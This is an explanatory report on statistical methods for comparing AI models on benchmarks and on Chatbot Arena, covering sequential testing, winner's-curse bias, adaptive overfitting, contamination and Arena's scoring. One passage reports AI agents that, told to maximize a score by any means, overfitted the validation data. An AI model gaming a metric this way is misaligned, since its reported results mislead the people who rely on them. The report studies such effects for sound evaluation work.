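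The analyst uses these amounts to rule out possible orderings of the models, including ties. For each ordering, the analyst averages the winnings of all the gamblers who should not profit if that ordering is true, and rules the ordering out permanently once the average reaches 20. If B were better than A, only the bets on A should not profit, and they average 41. If the models were tied, no bet should profit, and the average is 20.8. The analyst can therefore rule out both and conclude that A is better. The average for a tie only just passes 20, although a single planned test gave a p-value of about 0.0015, because a method that lets the analyst check at any time requires stronger evidence.

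With more models, the analyst reports only what all the surviving orderings share, such as a model's place in the top three. The guarantee holds under any dependence between models, because the expected value of an average is always the average of the expected values. Multiplying the gamblers' winnings instead of averaging them would generally require independence.

In the simulation with 200 checks, this method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs. In further simulations with independent, positively correlated and partly negatively correlated scores, the rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.0%. The method found true differences faster when scores were positively correlated, because positive covariance makes paired differences less noisy. Halfway through 4,000 items, it had found 70% of the true differences when scores were independent and 96% when their correlation was about 0.7.

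### What the method costs and saves

Khosravi and Huo also applied a version of their method for fixed benchmarks to results for 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The evaluator must run the items in random order, and the conclusions are about accuracy on the benchmark itself. Halfway through MMLU, this version had established 86% of the true differences between pairs of models. On WinoGrande, a 1,267-item test of common-sense reasoning, the figure was 26%. None of the 300 runs on the full set of models produced a false statement.

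An evaluator can save computing time by dropping each model as soon as the question about it is settled. Finding out which of the 395 models were in the top three took 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation and 15% to 47% of a full evaluation on the other five benchmarks, though a few models on four of them remained unresolved. Most models are far from the top three, so they drop out early. Answering the same question for only the 20 strongest models took 31% of a full MMLU evaluation.

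The method has less power early on than methods designed for a single check. After a quarter of a benchmark, those methods had found up to eight percentage points more of the true differences among the top 20 models. By halfway, the new method matched or beat the strongest of them on five of six benchmarks. It has an unfair advantage in later comparisons because it accounts for how few items remain, while the other methods treat the items as a sample from a larger population.

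### Choosing the best of 20 models

The betting method requires a fixed list of models and does not correct for how a developer chose them. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 0.70, on the same 1,000 items. Each score has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent standard normal variables averages 1.87, so if the scores were independent, the highest-scoring version would average about 2.7 points above its true accuracy.

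Dependence reduces this bias. If every pair of versions has a correlation of 0.64, each version's error is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers all 20 scores by the same amount, so it does not affect which version wins, and it averages zero, so it adds no bias. The standard deviation of each version's own part is √(1 − 0.64), or 0.6, times the full standard error, which reduces the bias to about 1.6 points.

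| Equally good versions tested | Average bias, independent scores (points) | Average bias, correlation 0.64 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

If model A were the best of 20 such versions and B had only one, subtracting the 1.6-point bias would reduce A's lead from 4 points to 2.4, or 1.9 paired standard errors. A larger test reduces the bias in points but not in standard errors, because the bias and the standard error both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. For the best of 20 independent scores, a nominal 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 60% of the time, however large the test.

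Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the best score also finds better models. Suppose the true accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and the correlation of the errors is again 0.64. The top scorer among 20 versions would score about 2.5 points above the average version, with about 1.4 points due to higher true accuracy and 1.1 due to luck.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2%, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

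Their method repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks, 268 of the 500 here, with replacement. It records how much higher each resample's winner scores on the resample than on the full test, then scales the average difference down to match the full test's size. Smaller resamples help because full-size ones treat the observed gaps between models as real, which also makes bootstrapped ranks unreliable for tied models. As a check, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and measured them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It can account only for models on the leaderboard, not for versions that a developer tested but never submitted.

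### Learning from the scores

The bias can be much larger when developers use earlier scores to design their next submission. Suppose a test has 1,000 true/false items. An attacker submits 100 lists of random answers, reverses every list that scores below 50%, and submits the majority answer to each item. The final list scores about 60%, although the same procedure would score 50% on new items. The best of the 100 lists would score only about 54%.

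As a defense for machine learning competitions, *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that publishes a new score, rounded, only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, the published score can change only about 100 times, so participants can learn little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions on a test set of n examples, the error in the best published score is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3), even if participants adapt to everything they see. With an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to √k. The Ladder provides an accurate score only for the best submission so far.

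*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a *reusable holdout* for a broader range of questions. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the hidden data. The analyst receives only the training result if the two are close, and otherwise receives the hidden result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget.

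Thresholdout was tested on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, with 10,000 attributes and random labels. Without it, an analyst who used both sets to select 500 attributes obtained an apparent accuracy of over 63% on the hidden set, although no method's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting.

### Why heavily used benchmarks remained informative

These results suggested that years of reuse might have made popular benchmarks worthless. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested this by building new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one.

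If adaptation to the old items had caused the drop, newer models' scores should have dropped most. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that their developers had had more time to adapt to the old test, yet those models still did better than older ones on the new test. Most of the drop more likely came from a difference between the old and new images.

Similarity between models may be part of the reason. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.6, close to the one in the example of 20 versions. The paper calculates that, for models chosen without looking at the test set, similarity allows about four times as many models to be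 evaluated on it with the same guarantee on how accurate their measured scores are.

More recent experiments also found modest effects. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to compare choosing training settings on the test set with choosing them on separate validation data, with 30 settings in each search. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but in 20 of 24 combinations of model design and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Rankings barely changed when the developers of all the models chose settings on the test set. Comparing the inflation with run-to-run variation is lenient, because averaging over many runs reduces that variation but not the bias. A model tuned on the test set also has an unfair advantage over one that was not.

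Developers may not need detailed scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models for eight tasks. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. But agents that had access to the validation data and were told to maximize the score by any means overfitted badly. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data.

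There is less reason to trust leaderboards that report many criteria. The Ladder reveals little because few submissions set a new record, but with many criteria, many more submissions can be the best under some weighting. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the test set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit proportional to √k. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of artificial submissions. When the attacker could see every result that no earlier submission had matched on all criteria, 95% of attacks produced a submission that ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, 49% did. Ordinary developers do not behave like this attacker, so these figures do not show how often this typically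 happens.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which visitors write prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many versions privately and could choose to publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors had submitted competing models from Cohere.

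*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model to measure the effect of noise alone. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because publishing the higher of two noisy ratings biases the result upward even when the models are identical. If these are 95% intervals, the bias here would average about six points.

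The size of the effect with many versions is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulation's variance is arbitrary, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That estimate is plausible for identical models if each rating has a standard error of about five points. The standard errors of the two Cohere copies were about twice as large, which would give a gain of about 24 points from 50 tests. The gain therefore depends heavily on how many votes each version receives.

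LMArena also says that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. This is an advantage over a fixed test set, where a lucky score never changes. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately. If a company then releases one of them, that version's score remains preliminary until it has received enough new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score permanently and limiting how many versions a company can test at a time, for example to three.

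New votes do not help if the tested model is not the one people can use. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference."

### Leaked test items

*Contamination* occurs when test items or their answers enter a model's training data. A model that would get 70% of new items right but has memorized a tenth of the test will score about 73%. This three-point bias is the same whether the test has 1,000 items or 100,000, whereas the bias from choosing the best of 20 independent scores falls from 2.7 points to 0.27. A larger test therefore makes a lead that comes from contamination look more convincing.

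Training on similar prompts can also raise a model's score without improving the model in general. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena responds that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard.

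Keeping the test items secret helps prevent contamination but not selection bias, because a developer who sees only the scores can still choose the version with the highest score, which may be partly due to luck.

### Held-out items, new items and limits on submissions

The most reliable remedy for selection bias is to choose a model on one set of items and measure it on another. With 1,000 items, a developer could use 500 to choose among 20 versions and 500 to test the winner. The final score would be unbiased, with a standard error of about 2.0 points instead of 1.4. Competitions on the website Kaggle use a similar split. Participants use a public leaderboard during the competition, and a private one, based on other items, determines the final ranking. The top score on the private leaderboard is still slightly inflated, because organizers choose the winner and report its score using the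 same items.

New items are better still, and they can also avoid contamination if they are written after the training data has been collected. They should closely resemble the old items, or a change in difficulty may look like overfitting.

Limiting submissions reduces the bias, but by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of versions tested. In the example with a correlation of 0.64, going from 27 equally good versions to three lowers the average bias from about 1.7 points to 0.7. Developers who cannot obtain new items should at least report how many versions they tested and publish all the scores, so that others can estimate the bias.

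## Which corrections do leaderboards and laboratories use?

Leaderboards and laboratories usually report one standard error or confidence interval for each model. This describes the uncertainty in a single score, but not in the difference between two models' scores on the same items. Readers can calculate the standard error of that difference, called the paired standard error, only if item-level results are public. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has no shared test set. It turns visitors' votes into scores and ranks, which need different corrections.

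### Evaluation software

Inspect is open-source evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, most of its built-in scorers report accuracy and a standard error by default. Users can cluster the standard error by a label such as subject. The confidence interval then uses Student's t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For right-or-wrong scores, AISI recommends the Wilson interval, which can also allow for clusters.

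If a model answers each item several times, Inspect averages the answers before calculating the standard error, which then covers data noise and whatever prediction noise remains. Users can turn the averaging off, but the standard metrics then receive every answer as a separate observation. In Miller's example, where the model's chances of answering items correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an unclustered standard error with ten answers per item would be half the correct size for conclusions about new items. Clustering by item would correct this.

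None of the built-in metrics compares two models. UK AISI suggests checking whether the confidence intervals for two models' accuracies overlap, but this is a poor test when the models share test items. In the original example with 1,000 items, the intervals for A and B would overlap until the models were about 5.8 points apart. That gap is 4.6 paired standard errors, while a single planned comparison requires only 1.96.

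The maintainers of Inspect Evals, the collection of tests built on Inspect, use paired differences to compare two models. With more models, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 190 for twenty, and Holm's procedure handles either easily. Abbas and colleagues consider comparisons of more than two models difficult because they mistakenly treat this growth as exponential.

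The maintainers also check that new implementations score within 5% of a reference score, often using a random 10% to 20% of the items to save money. A failed check on a small subset is weak evidence of a mistake. If a model gets 70% of 1,000 items right, its score on a random 100 of them will be more than five points away from 70% about one time in five, even if the implementation is correct.

Technical failures can also affect a comparison. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes a wrong answer from a broken run or a grading model that fails to return a verdict, and warns that such outcomes affect a metric's denominator. If different items lack verdicts for A and B, their accuracies cover different sets of items. The analyst should compare the models on the items with verdicts for both, and report how many items this leaves out.

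The LM Evaluation Harness, another open-source tool, stores each item's result under an identifying number, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *lm_eval.scorers*. An analyst can use that number to match two models' results on the same test and calculate their covariance.

### Published intervals and item-level results

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 is an early example of a laboratory publishing intervals with its scores. The report gives each model a separate 95% interval, and Wang notes that these extend about seven points either way on a small programming test. Combining two such intervals without the covariance gives a threshold of about ten points for a significant difference, and many of the reported gaps are smaller than that. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, so seven points would have been a better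 guess at the threshold.

A separate interval for each model does not determine the covariance between the models' scores, so a reader can only guess it. The same is true of any system card (the document a laboratory publishes about a new model) that gives only scores and separate intervals.

SWE-bench Verified is more useful in this respect because outsiders can obtain results for individual tasks and apply a correction that the leaderboard does not. Wang used these results to measure paired noise, and Qiu used them to study the effect of clustering by repository.

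### Intervals from repeated runs

Wang objects that Terminal-Bench's intervals cover only prediction noise, because people usually want to know about a model's ability rather than its performance on one list of questions. One exception is a list of important open problems, where the goal is to solve those particular problems. NIST lets evaluators choose between benchmark and generalized accuracy, as long as they state which one they chose.

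Both positions are sound. How much the choice matters depends on whether the reader wants a single score or a comparison. Wang's measurements for SWE-bench Verified imply these standard errors, in percentage points, when an evaluator averages five runs:

| | Same items, new runs | New items and new runs |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Gap between two models | 0.8 | 0.9 |

For a single score, an interval from repeated runs is less than a third as wide as it should be to generalize to new items. For the gap between two models, such an interval is nearly right, because most of the data noise cancels. Calculating it doesn't require pairing the models' results, since the two averages are independent when the items are fixed. A reader could take the two models' standard errors from repeated runs, add their squares and take the square root, which gives 0.8. The same calculation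 with ordinary standard errors gives 2.7, which is three times too large.

So on a test like SWE-bench Verified, the intervals that Wang criticizes would compare models better than ordinary unpaired ones. This would not hold on a test where different items are hard for different models, and this conclusion ignores clusters of related tasks. Wang's objection also becomes stronger as evaluators collect more answers per item. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the data noise in the score gap would equal the remaining prediction noise after averaging about 36 answers per item.

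A separate problem is that some evaluators estimate prediction noise from the standard deviation of only a few run averages. With five runs, this estimate is as unstable as one from five clusters, and can easily be half or one and a half times the correct value. Wang shows that item-level results can give a much better estimate. For example, the analyst can calculate the variance of the K answers to each item, average it over all n items, and divide by nK to get the squared standard error of the overall score. This estimate is more stable because it combines the variances of hundreds of items.

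### Guidance from NIST

NIST's report on statistical models, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommends that evaluators consider *generalized linear mixed models*. In a simple version, the chance p that language model m gets item i right satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = aₘ + dᵢ,

where aₘ is the language model's ability and dᵢ is how easy the item is. The analyst treats the values of dᵢ as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary.

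NIST applied this approach to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the approach makes more assumptions, and they are reliable only if those assumptions roughly hold.

The approach also estimates each item's difficulty, which can reveal faulty items. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

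The simple version above needs an added effect for each combination of language model and item when it is used for comparisons, much as the mixed model for MMLU-Pro described earlier needs an extra term. If each language model answers every item several times, omitting this effect makes the standard error of a gap between models too small for conclusions about new items.

General guidance on running evaluations is also developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's voluntary practices cover three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. A July guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of evaluation bodies, covers designing,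 coding, running and debugging automated evaluations.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so the items change constantly. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the original design, in which visitors learn the names of the two models only after voting. Most models never answer the same prompts, and many pairs may rarely be compared directly.

Arena connects these votes with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each AI model has a score R, and on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the probability that A beats B is

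1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

The software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. In the basic version, these scores make each model's expected number of wins against the opponents it faced equal its actual number of wins. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every score doesn't change them. The analyst therefore has to fix the overall level, for example by making the scores average zero.

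Some gaps on the leaderboard are small. In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 1527 to 1520, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site. Under the formula, a seven-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader about 51% of the time. With only direct votes between the two models and no ties, it would take about 9,500 votes for that gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

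Each vote is a paired comparison, because both models answer the same prompt, but pairing does not have the same benefit here as on a shared test set. Two similar models agree on most test items, so the gap between their accuracies can be estimated precisely. When a voter compares two similar answers, each is about equally likely to win, and the variance of a vote is then near its maximum.

The scores also depend on each other differently. If K equally good models all meet equally often and their scores average zero, the errors in any two scores have a correlation of −1/(K − 1). With 100 models, that is about −0.01, so combining two models' standard errors as if they were independent is nearly correct, though real battles are less balanced. Wang adds that Arena's intervals combine direct votes between two models with votes involving every other model, so they may not reflect anything unusual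 about a particular pair.

Arena, then called LMArena, released the code behind its scores as Arena-Rank. The code calculates 95% intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap that Arena used earlier. It also reweights the votes to treat models with fewer battles fairly. Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check the method but cannot fully reproduce the current covariance matrix.

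### Corrections for bias on Arena

Some of Arena's corrections deal with bias, which more votes would not remove. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the biases separately from the AI models' scores. It adjusts for the style of an answer in the same way.

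How Arena removes old models can also affect its rankings, because the Bradley–Terry model uses shared opponents to compare models that were never matched directly. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that Arena had retired many models without telling their developers, and argued that this made the rankings less reliable. Arena now promises a public list of retired models in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

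Agent Arena, a leaderboard that Arena launched in June 2026, scores the behavior of AI agents in real sessions. Two of its measures had the denominator problem described earlier, in which a model's own behavior decides which cases count. One measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, so an agent whose commands never failed earned no credit. The other measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to succeed. In autumn 2026, Arena changed the first measure to count failures per command and the second to cover every turn it can judge.

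### Arena's rank spread

Arena publishes each model's score with a *rank spread*, the range of ranks the model could hold given all the confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

IT之家's summary lists Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 ± 4 in early September 2026. Their intervals overlap, so either could rank above the other.

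The rule is stricter than a single test: two intervals with equal width and independent errors separate only when the gap exceeds 2.77 standard errors of the difference, while a single test requires 1.96. With five equally good models, this keeps the chance of at least one false separation just under 5%. Because the cutoff does not rise with the number of models, that chance grows to about 15% with ten equally good models and 38% with twenty. Arena's rank spreads are therefore too conservative for comparing two models chosen in advance, but not conservative enough for a statement about a long list of models.

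Arena also describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can contradict its own score intervals. Suppose model A's interval is 10 to 12, B's is 7 to 9 and C's is 8 to 11. A's rank spread is 1–2 and B's is 2–3, so they overlap at second place even though A's whole interval lies above B's.

### Ranks for particular prompts

A single score for each model averages over every kind of prompt. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) let each model's score depend on features of the prompt, such as its length. They build simultaneous intervals for the differences between scores and convert these into rank sets. They argue against Arena's method of deriving ranks from a separate interval for each model, because the result can be too cautious or misleading.

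One example applies the method to five older models and a dataset of about 55,000 votes. As prompts get longer, the estimated order changes and the rank sets widen until the data no longer support a clear order among several of the models. Each model's score is assumed to change linearly with prompt length, and conclusions about unusually long prompts depend heavily on that assumption.

Splitting the votes by task leaves fewer for each ranking. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) assumes that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences between models across tasks, so votes on one task help to estimate scores on related tasks. The resulting gaps between models' scores are strongly dependent, because they share models, votes and estimated abilities. Li and colleagues calculate the joint covariance of these gaps and use a bootstrap that preserves it. For each task,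 the method labels a model as in the top group, outside it or unresolved. In tests on Arena data covering ten tasks and thirty models, it settled more cases than ranking each task separately did.

### When earlier votes decide which models meet

A platform can save votes by choosing pairs of models whose relative strength is still uncertain. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, show that this needs a correction because the Bradley–Terry model is only an approximation. When it is wrong, frequently compared pairs have more influence on the scores.

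Suppose voters prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. If voters compare each pair equally often, the three models get equal scores. If they compare A and B eight times as often as either of the other pairs, A scores about 58 points above B, however many votes they cast. Weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability of choosing that pair makes the scores equal again. Arena also reweights its votes, and says its scores are unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities.

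Sargent and colleagues also use an AI judge to predict votes on extra prompts, and human votes to correct the judge's bias. The platform may use the extra prompts when choosing pairs, so the prediction and the correction can be dependent. The researchers therefore prove that the two converge jointly. Their method uses the same data to estimate how much weight to give the judge, but these estimates converge to constants, so their errors do not matter in large samples, as in Slutsky's theorem.

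The method gives a poor judge little weight, so in large samples the scores are at least as precise as they would be with human votes alone. In simulations, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. The guarantee applies to one evaluation at a planned time, not to a leaderboard that people check every day.

More precise methods would help on Arena's specialized leaderboards. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026 the top model on the math leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

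### What each practice can support

| Practice | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Total scores without intervals | Which model scored higher on these items in this run |
| Separate intervals based on item scores, as in Inspect and the Llama 3 report | How well one model would do on similar new items |
| Intervals from repeated runs, as on Terminal-Bench | How well a model does on these exact items, and which of two models does better on them |
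| Public item-level results, as for SWE-bench Verified | Which model would do better on similar new items, once an analyst pairs the scores and allows for clusters |
| NIST's mixed models | How well a model would do on similar new items, if the assumptions hold |
| Arena scores with intervals | How often Arena's voters would prefer one model to another on the site's current mix of prompts |
| Arena's rank spread | A rough range for a model's rank, with less than 95% confidence for a long list of similar models |
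| Rank sets for particular prompts or tasks | Which models are best for one kind of request, if the assumed pattern across prompts or tasks holds |
| Votes weighted by the inverse of the sampling probability | Overall ranks at a planned time, even if earlier votes influenced which models met |
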